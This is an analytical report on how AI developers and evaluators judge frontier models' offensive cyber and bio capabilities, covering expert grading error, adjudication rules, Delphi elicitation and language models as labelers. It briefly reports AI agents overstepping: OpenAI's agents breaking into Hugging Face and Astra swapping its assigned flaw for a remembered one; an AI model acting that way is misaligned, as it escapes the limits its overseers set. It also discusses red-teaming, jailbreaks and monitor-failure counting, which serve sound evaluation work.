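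Krishna and colleagues give even less detail about the expert assessment of cyber risk, reporting neither scores nor the number of testers. Amazon's security teams tried to get the model to help develop malware that evades detection and to find flaws in old versions of open-source software. They concluded that the model met Amazon's safety requirements.

That conclusion relies partly on the model's refusals and content filters. The filters also stopped Nova Premier from finishing an exploit in one capture-the-flag challenge. Amazon counted that challenge as unsolved, whereas OpenAI counts refusals as successes. Amazon's result is therefore better evidence about the model as released than about what someone could do with it after a jailbreak.

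Grading errors can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose a company's threshold is a 50 percent success rate, and its experts recognize 85 percent of real successes (their sensitivity) and 90 percent of real failures (their specificity). If the model truly succeeds on 52 percent of tasks, its recorded success rate will be:

0.85 × 52% + 0.10 × 48% = 49%

The model exceeds the threshold, but the company will record it as below. With other thresholds, the same experts' labels can make a model look more capable than it is.

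| Threshold on the recorded score | True success rate needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 13% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 80% | 93% |
| 90% | Impossible to reach |

Suppose experts label 10 percent of a model's failures as successes and 15 percent of its successes as failures. The recorded score would then overstate a low success rate and understate a high one, and a model that succeeded every time would score only 85 percent. Adding tasks would not fix this, but a company that knew its experts' error rates could correct the score by subtracting 10 points and dividing the result by 0.75.

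Some raters are stricter than others. Suppose their strictness varies with a standard deviation of 6 points. If one rater grades every task, this variation gives the score a 95 percent margin of error of about 12 points, however many tasks there are. If four raters share the work, the margin is about 6 points. The next table adds the sampling error for a model that succeeds about half the time.

| Number of raters | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
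|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±15 points | ±12 points | ±12 points |
| 4 | ±11 points | ±7 points | ±6 points |
| 16 | ±10 points | ±4 points | ±3 points |

Splitting 100 tasks among four raters reduces the margin slightly more than having one rater grade 1,000 tasks, and requires a tenth of the grading. These calculations assume the raters differ independently, which may not be true of raters who trained together.

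A rater's strictness matters less when the company only wants to know whether a new model is more capable than the last one, provided the same person grades both. But if a different rater grades each release, the scores could differ by up to about 17 points even if the models are equally capable.

### GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's highest level, Critical, if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the threshold. The final rating was therefore based on a positive finding, unlike the rating for GPT-5.3-Codex.

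Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into exploits. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated because Astra's training data probably included information about some of the older flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

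The company also relied on tests that its experts supervised. Besides attacking the browser described earlier, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours. The experts could not suggest ideas or steer the research, so their skill should not have inflated the result.

Astra's exploits worked, but someone still had to judge whether they met the definition. The supervised tests OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system, which is little evidence for "many" systems. Astra also broke 10 of 22 targets in an internal test, but OpenAI does not rely on those targets as its main line of defense.

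Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 real-world challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its browser test had one layer of protection switched off, so Astra's attack would not have fully compromised an ordinary browser. Astra got past that layer in OpenAI's test. OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 subagents, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not say in its report whether the model is Critical.

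OpenAI uses numerical thresholds for biology, but these also depend on judgment. It chose a threshold of 0.60 for a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI doesn't report how widely their answers varied. Astra scored 0.40, so the experts could have disagreed quite a lot without changing the result.

The choice of expert baseline matters more in a test of correcting errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI set the threshold at 54 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 45 percent with refusals counted as successes, so it failed. OpenAI reported that the median expert scored 42 percent, so Astra would have passed if the threshold had been the median score. This did not affect the overall rating, because Astra passed the other three tests at that level.

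### Different readings of Mythos Preview

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Skeptics thought the company was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on several tests. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI could not determine how much better the model was at finding flaws.

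People disagreed partly because they were discussing different versions of Claude Mythos Preview. An early version performed about as well as GPT-5.5, but the one Anthropic gave to partners in April was much stronger. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished a second simulation. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also both scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, so those tests were too easy to show a difference between them.

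The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret because organizations also searched more intensively. In May, 21 organizations recorded 262 percent more high-severity and critical flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited code library, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools. The model found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. But other AI tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find.

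One benchmark's creators estimated that only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws could be exploited in the way the test required, so Epoch AI treated 65 percent as a perfect score. A raw score of 40 percent thus became 62 percent. Epoch AI found that assuming any maximum of 50 percent or more gave similar results. Companies could run a similar check on their difficulty ratings and thresholds, and report whether a reasonable alternative would have changed the finding.

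### From capability to harm

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a capability score cannot show how dangerous a model is, because the danger also depends on how many attackers would use it and how much damage they would do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate these factors. Nine cybersecurity experts looked at benchmark results and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage in one attack scenario. They then discussed their differences and estimated again.

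The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities than for probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. They also varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so experts may disagree most about the models that matter most. Moderate differences can become large because the model multiplies the factors. An expert whose figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each twice a colleague's will predict eight times as much harm. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, but the separate estimates show which factor experts disagree about.

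A trial with human participants avoids some of this guesswork, but its results can quickly go out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, describe an earlier RAND study in which people tried capture-the-flag challenges with help from 2025 chatbots. The uplift was not statistically significant, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours. In 2026, the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, using simple prompts that required no real cyber knowledge. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A company that had applied the chatbot result to agents would have badly underestimated what a novice could do with an agent.

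### The cost of precaution

As with a blocking threshold, the right rating depends on how bad each mistake would be. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected is nine times as bad as restricting a safe one, the cutoff is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 2 percent chance, which is below that cutoff, or a 40 percent chance, which is well above it. Outsiders could judge a precautionary rating better if the company published its estimate of that chance.

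Using more raters can spare some models unnecessary restrictions without raising the risk of missing a dangerous one. With one rater and a margin of 12 points, a cautious company with a 50 percent threshold would have to restrict every model that scored above 38 percent. With four raters, the margin would fall to 6 points, and the company would only have to restrict models that scored above 44 percent.

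The restrictions on GPT-5.3-Codex were fairly mild. Logged-in users could use its cyber abilities by default, but OpenAI required people who often did high-risk dual-use work to verify their identity. Astra's rating led to stricter restrictions. OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first planned to give only a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work. It warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including defensive work and tasks with no obvious connection to security. The rating caused only part of the delay, because OpenAI was also tightening its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

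In Astra's case, OpenAI replaced the precautionary finding with a firmer one in less than four weeks. Reaching a firmer finding is harder when a company's tests can no longer show that a model falls short. OpenAI has retired its capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench because the latest models score near the top, so passing them is weak evidence of how capable a model is. Without harder tests, every new model would get a High rating by default. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests in which people actively defend the target. These would be more realistic, but they cost more to build, and a model's score would depend partly on the defenders' skill.

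## How adjudication changes labels

When experts disagree about an exploit, the company has two or three labels for it, but a training set or a threshold decision usually needs one. Adjudication is any procedure that turns conflicting labels into one final label. Different procedures can produce different final labels from the same expert judgments, so a company can change its reference labels by changing the procedure, even if no expert changes their mind.

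### Voting rules

Suppose three experts independently label 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are truly harmful. Each expert has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. The table groups the outputs by how many experts mark them as harmful.

| Experts who mark the output harmful | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Chance that the output is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51 | 10 | 84% |
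| Two | 38 | 267 | 13% |
| One | 10 | 2,406 | 0.4% |
| None | 1 | 7,217 | 0.01% |

When three experts rate an output, it counts as harmful under majority vote if at least two mark it harmful, under an any-rater rule if at least one does, and under unanimity only if all three do.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmless outputs labeled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert alone | 80% | 90% | 990 |
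| Any rater flags | 99.2% | 72.9% | 2,683 |
| Majority vote | 89.6% | 97.2% | 277 |
| Unanimity | 51.2% | 99.9% | 10 |

Majority vote is better than a single expert on both measures. Each of the other two rules improves one measure but worsens the other. Even under majority vote, false alarms outnumber correct "harmful" labels three to one because harmful outputs are rare.

With more than two categories, labelers may not reach a majority. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, three workers chose three different labels for 152 of 3,600 items, and a senior researcher decided those cases. Three experts using Anthropic's four cyber categories could also choose three different labels.

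Security researchers already use rules between these extremes to label malware. VirusTotal scans a file with dozens of antivirus programs and reports how many flag it. *Maat* (2020) found that a threshold of three or four flags labeled a set of recent Android apps more accurately than a threshold of one flag or half of the programs. The accuracy of these fixed thresholds fluctuated within four months as VirusTotal's results changed. A company may similarly need to recheck a voting rule for uplift as its experts and their tools change.

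A company can save time by having two experts label everything and a senior expert decide only the disagreements. In the example, the senior expert would read about 1,800 outputs instead of 10,000. If the senior expert is only as accurate as the other two and judges independently, the results will be the same as under majority vote. Even a senior expert who is always right can't correct the errors the first two share, because those outputs are never sent for review. In the example, the first two both miss four harmful outputs and both label 99 harmless ones as harmful, so sensitivity can't rise above 96 percent and false alarms can't fall below 99.

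### Discussion to consensus

Experts can also discuss each disagreement until they settle on a label. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared this method with majority vote for grading diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs on a five-point scale, then discussed every photograph they had graded differently.

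Discussion changed 113 of the majority grades, raising 97 and lowering 16. Individual specialists had recognized 74 to 82 percent of the cases graded at least moderate in the final consensus. A majority of them had recognized 88 percent, and they identified the other 12 percent only in discussion.

Some of these errors were oversights. Krause and colleagues also compared the consensus with a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, accounted for 36 percent of the differences. Discussion works well for such errors because one person can point to what the others overlooked. An expert who has found the one dangerous step in a long cyber transcript could likewise show it to the other reviewers. The specialists also found gray areas in the official definitions and settled them by agreeing on more precise definitions.

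The specialists discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on, so if all three overlooked the same damage, the consensus label was wrong. Each specialist was still scored as correct in such cases, which probably made their accuracy scores too high.

Changing the reference labels also changed the AI models' measured performance. Krause and colleagues measured this by the area under the curve, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

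| Model | Against majority vote | Against consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Older model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| New model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The new model's advantage over the older one was 0.034 under majority vote and 0.044 under consensus, so a company that used only majority labels would have underestimated the improvement.

Discussion takes a lot of expert time, but Krause and colleagues used it for only 0.22 percent of the images they developed the model with. They used those images to choose the model's design and settings, and trained it on more than 1.6 million images labeled without discussion. They also changed the model and added training data, so the consensus labels may explain only part of the improvement. Still, a company with little expert time could reasonably devote it to the examples it uses to tune and test a classifier.

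### Shared errors

The voting example assumes that the experts' errors are independent. Suppose instead that on half of all outputs, the three experts give the same answer, right or wrong, because they share a habit from their training. They judge the other half independently, and each still has 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity.

| Rule | Sensitivity, independent errors | Sensitivity, partly shared errors | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, partly shared errors |
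|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rater flags | 99.2% | 89.6% | 2,683 | 1,836 |
| Majority vote | 89.6% | 84.8% | 277 | 634 |
| Unanimity | 51.2% | 65.6% | 10 | 500 |

The three rules now differ much less, and all three would give the same labels as a single expert if the experts always agreed. The chance that a unanimous harmful label is correct also falls, from 84 percent to 12 percent.

Breast cancer screening gives a rare chance to check this against outcomes, because doctors later learn which women had cancer. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) followed up 106,093 mammograms for two years. A single radiologist detected 63.9 percent of cancers on average. Referring every woman whom either of two radiologists flagged raised this to 68.8 percent. If the two radiologists' errors had been independent, it would have risen to about 87 percent.

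Some of the shared misses were probably unavoidable, since a cancer that developed after the screening could not have been on the mammogram. The second radiologist could also see the first one's opinion, although the instructions were to decide before looking at it. When the two radiologists discussed their disagreements instead of referring every woman either of them had flagged, they spared 25 women a referral and missed one more cancer.

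A second reader may add more when they can't see the first reader's decision. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms, a blinded second reader raised the number of cancers detected by 13 percent, compared with about 8 percent in the study by Duijm and colleagues. Of the additional recalls, 82 were cancers and 530 were false alarms. The two screening programs also differed in other ways, including the type of mammogram, so blinding may not explain the whole difference.

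Adjudicating only disagreements leaves shared errors in place. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women in Norway, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently. For 23 percent of the cancers that screening detected, only one radiologist had flagged the mammogram, so a rule requiring both to flag it would have missed those cancers. But for 735 of the 911 cancers that appeared between screenings (81 percent), both radiologists had passed the mammogram, so it never went to a consensus meeting.

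A company can look for errors that labelers share by also sending some undisputed labels to adjudication. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) describes an AI safety dataset in which two people agreed on 85.5 percent of 27,819 labels for what a system should do. Adjudicators reviewed the 4,032 disagreements and 932 cases in which both people agreed but a model's assessment differed. This can find errors the two people share, unless the model makes the same errors. A random sample of undisputed labels would avoid that limitation.

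Such a review can greatly change a detector's score. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. They agreed on labels for 1,339 sections of text and marked errors in only six. Against these labels, GPT-5 had a precision of 2 percent as an error detector, so nearly all the errors it flagged counted as false alarms. Medical experts then reviewed the disputed sections, including those that only GPT-5 had flagged. Against the new labels, the same GPT-5 judgments had a precision of 90 percent.

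The second figure somewhat overstates how well GPT-5 did. GPT-5's own flags helped determine which sections the experts reviewed, and the experts read its comments before giving their final labels. They also counted some problems, such as false citations, that the first annotators had not been asked to check. GPT-5 did worse when Cecil and Freedman ran it again and didn't have experts review the new flags. But its comments can't account for all the errors the experts found, because the experts recorded a major error in 35 percent of their judgments before reading any comments.

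### Agreement after discussion

When experts discuss an output until they agree on a label, their final agreement is perfect no matter how much they disagreed at the start. They may have found the right answer, or they may have deferred to the most senior or confident person. Their final agreement doesn't show whether another group would choose the same label.

Cecil and Freedman gave some disputed sections to two adjudicators. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81 percent of sections, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05, because the experts labeled most sections as errors and would often have agreed by chance. One adjudicator's decision therefore poorly predicted which sections another would consider correct.

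Papers don't always state when experts gave the labels used to calculate agreement. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), an AI safety dataset, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 for samples on which three experts had initially chosen three different labels. Kappa for those first choices would have been negative, so the 0.74 must describe a later stage. Leaving out disputed items also raises kappa. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), kappa among seven automated judges rose from 0.232 to 0.805 after the researchers removed the responses on which the vote was close or that only a few judges labeled harmful.

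A company should publish how well its experts agreed before they discussed their labels, ideally with the number of outputs that received each combination of votes. For example, *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate phones, calculates agreement from two experts' independent labels, before a third expert settles disputes, and reports borderline cases separately. The 95 percent interval for kappa on the 40 borderline cases was 0.57 to 0.91, so a sample this small gives only a rough estimate of agreement.

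The company should then report how many labels adjudication changed and in which direction. If nearly all the changes made labels more severe, as in the retina study, the experts may have been overlooking harm, or the discussion may have biased them toward caution. Agreement after discussion can be a useful record of how far the experts converged, and Sun and colleagues use it that way.

A fresh rater should label a sample without seeing the existing labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant speech on TikTok, an independent expert relabeled 120 of 1,200 comments and matched the crowd's majority label on 88.3 percent, with a kappa of 0.73. For cyber labels, the sample should include some outputs that the experts agreed were harmless and extra outputs that they labeled harmful, because harmful ones are rare in ordinary traffic. A rater from outside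 the company would also be less likely to share its experts' labeling habits.

### Delphi rounds

The answer to many capability questions is a quantity, such as how much a model would raise an attacker's chance of success. In a Delphi study, experts estimate the quantity separately, learn what the others think, and then estimate again. Murray and colleagues used a version called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

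Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Experienced forecasters led the discussion, and the experts then revised their estimates alone. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which describes an earlier study of AI-assisted malware, says that the discussion is meant to clarify wording and share evidence, not to reach a consensus. Experts who remain unconvinced can keep their original answers.

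Murray and colleagues also kept the experts' views separate when they combined the results. Their simulation draws one expert at a time and uses that person's answers for every factor. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both the number of attacks and the damage from each, and another expects no change. The first predicts four times as much harm and the second predicts the same amount as now, for an average of 2.5 times. Averaging each factor first would give 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times, and would hide that neither expert expects a result close to that.

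The experts' stated confidence did not consistently indicate how much weight their answers deserved. Experts far from the group's average should usually give wider ranges, since their colleagues know something about the question too. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they had ignored the baseline. A facilitator can ask the expert about an estimate like that, whereas a simple average would include it unchecked.

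The main drawback of Delphi is the amount of work it requires from experts. A single ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and an explanation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) puts the commitment at up to a month of part-time work for one risk model. Delphi is therefore practical for a few important capability judgments but not for thousands of training labels.

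### Estimating each rater's error rates

Majority vote gives every expert the same weight, even if some are much more accurate. Suppose two experts both have a sensitivity of 80 percent, but the first has a specificity of 99 percent and the second 70 percent. The first expert is 80 times as likely to label an output harmful if it is harmful than if it is harmless, while the second is only 2.7 times as likely, so a harmful label from the first is much stronger evidence that an output is harmful.

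In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate these error rates without knowing the correct labels. The calculation starts with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and uses them to estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity. From those estimates, it calculates how likely each output is to be harmful. It then uses these probabilities to re-estimate the raters' error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. Researchers who outline tumors and other structures in medical images use a similar method called STAPLE, according to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022).

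The basic model assumes that raters make independent errors. If two of three experts misread a rule in the same way, their agreement will raise their estimated accuracy, and the model will give less weight to the third expert, who is right. The estimates also require many labels from each rater, and the sensitivity estimates will be rough if harmful outputs are rare. A company could check the estimates by mixing in outputs with known answers, such as exploits that its engineers have already run, although running an exploit only shows that it works.

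### Keeping the disagreement

A company can also skip adjudication for some outputs and record that, for example, three of five experts considered an output harmful. Whether this makes sense depends on why the experts disagreed. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish questions with one observable answer, questions with clear rules but some ambiguous cases, and questions that depend on people's own beliefs and experience. Disagreement on the first kind is an error to correct, but removing disagreement on the third kind discards information about what people think.

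Judging a cyber output can involve deciding whether an exploit runs, whether a partial exploit gives "meaningful" help, and how much risk to accept in order to help defenders. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) proposes that adjudicators record the source of a disagreement before choosing a label. The source might be a labeling mistake, missing context, ambiguous wording or a conflict between criteria. The published dataset would include this record.

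Forcing agreement can make labels less useful. Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, defined television violence so rigidly that their raters agreed well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A company could get consistent labels by calling every program that triggers a flaw an exploit, even though many are written to test patches.

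Labels can also support a decision when agreement is low. Kraus and Kroll compared two classifiers meant to keep controversial questions away from a workplace chatbot, and the stricter one flagged 988 questions that the other allowed. Eighty people then judged samples of 50 such questions. Their agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.21, but on average they considered most of the questions subjective or based on values, so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter classifier. But the participants weren't asked whether the chatbot should refuse to answer, so the choice also relied on the researchers' judgment.

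Keeping the votes changes how a classifier learns and how its score is calculated. Suppose three of five experts mark an output harmful. One classifier gives it a 60 percent score and another gives it 99 percent. A common measure of error is cross-entropy:

error = −q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

Here p is the classifier's score and q is the label. Treating the majority label as certain sets q to 1 and gives errors of 0.51 for the first classifier and 0.01 for the second. Setting q to the actual share of votes, 0.6, gives errors of 0.67 and 1.85, so the first classifier is better. Scoring against majority labels therefore favors classifiers that are confident where experts are divided.

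The share of experts who mark an output can differ widely from the probability that the output is harmful. In the three-expert example, an output that two experts marked had only a 13 percent chance of being harmful. A company that wants to block outputs above a certain risk has to convert votes to probabilities, using estimates of its experts' error rates and the prevalence of harm.

Disagreements can remain informative after adjudication. In the Norwegian study, the odds of a cancer before the next screening were 2.4 times as high for women whose mammograms the radiologists had discussed and dismissed as for women whom both radiologists had passed. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest more personalized follow-up for the women whose mammograms were discussed. An AI company could likewise allow a disputed request but look more closely at later requests from the same account.

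### Choosing a rule

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful output than to raise a false alarm. In the three-expert example, letting any one rater flag an output catches about 10 more harmful outputs than majority vote but adds 2,406 false alarms, so it is worth doing only if a miss is at least 250 times as bad as a false alarm. Unanimity is better than majority vote if a miss is less than 7 times as bad. Majority vote is best between 7 and 250.

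These limits also depend on how common harmful outputs are. If half the outputs were harmful, as in many test sets, labeling an output harmful whenever any rater flagged it would be worthwhile once a miss was 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that chose this rule because it worked well on such a test set could be overwhelmed by false alarms when its experts labeled ordinary traffic.

For a misuse classifier, it makes sense to keep the individual votes in the training data and adjust for caution through the blocking threshold. If a company labels an output harmful whenever any expert flags it and also sets a low threshold, it applies its caution twice and will block more than it intended. Test labels need high specificity, because benign outputs mislabeled as harmful can make a good classifier appear to miss most attacks. A majority vote followed by a second review of each harmful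 label would be a reasonable way to produce them. Suspending someone's account calls for stronger evidence, such as independent agreement between experts who have seen the whole session.

OpenAI requires two labelers to confirm a tester's report of a monitor failure before counting it. This rule excludes many mistaken reports, but it can also exclude real failures. If each labeler independently recognized 80 percent of real failures, both would confirm only 64 percent of them. The rule is therefore better for deciding whether to accept a particular report than for estimating how often the monitor fails.

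Missing one expert-level attack could be a serious mistake in a capability finding, so a company has good reason to investigate any output that even one expert considers dangerous. But that expert's label shouldn't settle the finding. If a model produced 20 outputs with no real uplift, at least one of the three experts in the example would almost certainly flag one of them, and a majority vote would still flag at least one 43 percent of the time. With enough outputs, any model would look dangerous under either rule. A flag should instead lead to a test, such as running the exploit or checking whether a weaker model can write it.

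If experts still disagree after the tests, a Delphi study can show how far apart they are, but the company has to decide in advance how to combine their answers. Suppose it will restrict any model with at least a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Five experts put the chance at 2 percent and four put it at 40 percent. The median is 2 percent and the mean is 19 percent, so the company would restrict the model only if it used the mean. The mean is the better choice if the company trusts the experts equally and wants to minimize expected harm, because the median would stay at 2 percent even if the four worried experts were certain that the model was dangerous.

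## Language models as raters

Most companies can't spare enough expert time to have several experts read each output and another check a sample of their labels. Language models are much cheaper. Between May 11 and 19, 2026, Young and Moody requested 33,375 labels from five models without paying per label. Whether such labels can replace an expert's depends heavily on the question the models are asked.

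### The malicious-code prompt bank

Young and Moody combined 6,675 prompts from eight public collections. Five models, from NVIDIA, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Zhipu AI, labeled each prompt as "code" (a request for working software, such as a keylogger) or "knowledge" (a request for an explanation, plan or tutorial). A label became final if at least three of the five models assigned it. This gave 4,748 code prompts and 1,923 knowledge prompts, and left 4 unresolved.

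Fleiss' kappa was 0.767, with a 95 percent interval of 0.755 to 0.777, and all five models agreed on 77 percent of prompts. The collections differed widely:

| Collection | Prompts | Labeled code | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 1,993 | 92.5% | −0.02 |
| MalwareBench | 320 | 320 | 98.9% | −0.01 |
| RedCode | 160 | 160 | 85.0% | −0.08 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 473 | 97.5% | −0.01 |
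| Scam2Prompt | 1,377 | 971 | 90.1% | 0.77 |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 702 | 83.9% | 0.66 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 123 | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| JailbreakBench | 10 | 6 | 95.6% | Too few prompts |

The first four kappas are near zero because of the prevalence paradox. Young and Moody call them uninformative and rely on percent agreement instead. But RedCode's kappa is informative, because no two models ever voted "knowledge" on the same prompt. On 60 of its 160 prompts, one model voted "knowledge" and the other four voted "code". If the rarer label had been "harmful", 85 percent agreement would have hidden the fact that no two models agreed on a single harmful prompt.

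NVIDIA's model, Nemotron-3-Super, disagreed with the others most often, and kappa rises to 0.832 without it. Removing it changes 183 final labels, nearly all to "unresolved", and Young and Moody argue from this that its disagreements identify contested prompts. But removing any one of the other models changes 181 to 223 labels, because a panel of four can split evenly. Nemotron's votes don't seem more informative than the other models' votes.

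Sorting these prompts is much easier than judging uplift. The models only had to recognize what kind of answer a prompt asked for, which is often clear from a verb such as "write" or "explain". The label doesn't record whether a request is harmful. The instructions use a request for a detailed terrorist plan as an example of "knowledge", while Scam2Prompt's 971 code prompts look like ordinary programming tasks. To judge uplift, a model would have to read the output and compare it with what other tools can do.

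### Does a stable label measure something real?

The bank extends an earlier one from Young and Moody (2026), *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, in which three general-purpose models, from Anthropic, Google and Zhipu AI, and two coding models, from OpenAI and Alibaba, labeled 3,133 prompts with a kappa of 0.876. The new panel gave 94.5 percent of those prompts the same final label as the earlier panel. On the 3,031 prompts that both panels resolved, their Cohen's kappa was 0.952. Young and Moody conclude that the distinction is "a stable underlying construct" and not an artifact of particular judges.

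Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next was on both panels, although Young and Moody write that the panels had "no judge in common". Zhipu AI's GLM-5 was also on the earlier panel, and its successor, GLM-5.1, was on the new one. This overlap can't explain most of the agreement between the panels, because one or two votes don't make a majority. The panels' final labels also match each other better than individual models' labels do. Kappa between pairs of models on the new panel ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, so a company that used only one of them should expect less stable labels.

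A bigger limitation is that both panels received identical instructions, including eight worked examples. The match shows that different models apply those instructions in the same way, but not that people would, or that the labels would stay the same if the instructions were reworded. The models agreed less in a pilot with two extra categories, "mixed" and "unclear", which Young and Moody then dropped. They have not yet compared the labels with human ones, though they propose having two people label 300 prompts.

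Stability is also a weak test of whether a label matters. Two programs that check whether a prompt has more than 20 words would agree perfectly about a real property of the prompt, but length is a poor guide to danger. The difference between asking for code and asking for an explanation is also real, but the panels did not address whether it tracks uplift.

Young and Moody attribute the fall in kappa from 0.876 to 0.767 to the harder prompts they added, but those can't fully explain it. Kappa also fell on CySecBench, from 0.775 to 0.664, even though both panels labeled the same prompts from that dataset. The first panel left more prompts unlabeled, which may account for part of the difference, and the choice of models probably matters too.

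### Refusals

OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, returned no label for 123 prompts. These prompts failed on every attempt while harmless test prompts went through, so Young and Moody attribute the failures to a content filter at the company that routed the requests. Of the 123 prompts, 115 came from AdvBench, which is 22 percent of AdvBench's prompts.

The other four models all agreed on 109 of these prompts, so the missing votes usually made no difference. But all four unresolved prompts lacked GPT-OSS-120B's vote, and the remaining models had split two against two. This contradicts Young and Moody's statement that the refusals left no prompt unresolved.

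Content filters could distort a study of harm or uplift more, because they are most likely to remove votes on the most openly harmful material. Treating each refusal as a vote for "harmful" would not solve the problem, since a filter may react to the topic instead of the content. A company can avoid an outside filter by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but the model itself may still refuse.

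### Comparisons with people

No study seems to compare a model's labels for offensive cyber uplift with those of several independent experts, though a few have made this comparison on related questions.

In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two PhD students in security checked whether reports from automated code audits described a known flaw. Sun and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro score the same 192 explanations of web attacks that their two experts scored. In *FUSE* (2026), Jin, Zhang and colleagues asked three experts in chemical and biological safety to score how well models resisted repeated pressure to give dangerous help, and how usable any help they gave was. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which is further from cybersecurity, six people judged whether chatbot responses broke a given rule.

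| Question | Measure | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report match a known flaw? | Same answer | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Is the attack explanation accurate? | Weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Is it complete? | Weighted kappa | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Does it consider context? | Weighted kappa | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| How well did the model resist? | Intraclass correlation | 0.91 | 0.51 |
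| How usable is the harmful content? | Intraclass correlation | 0.85 | 0.51 |
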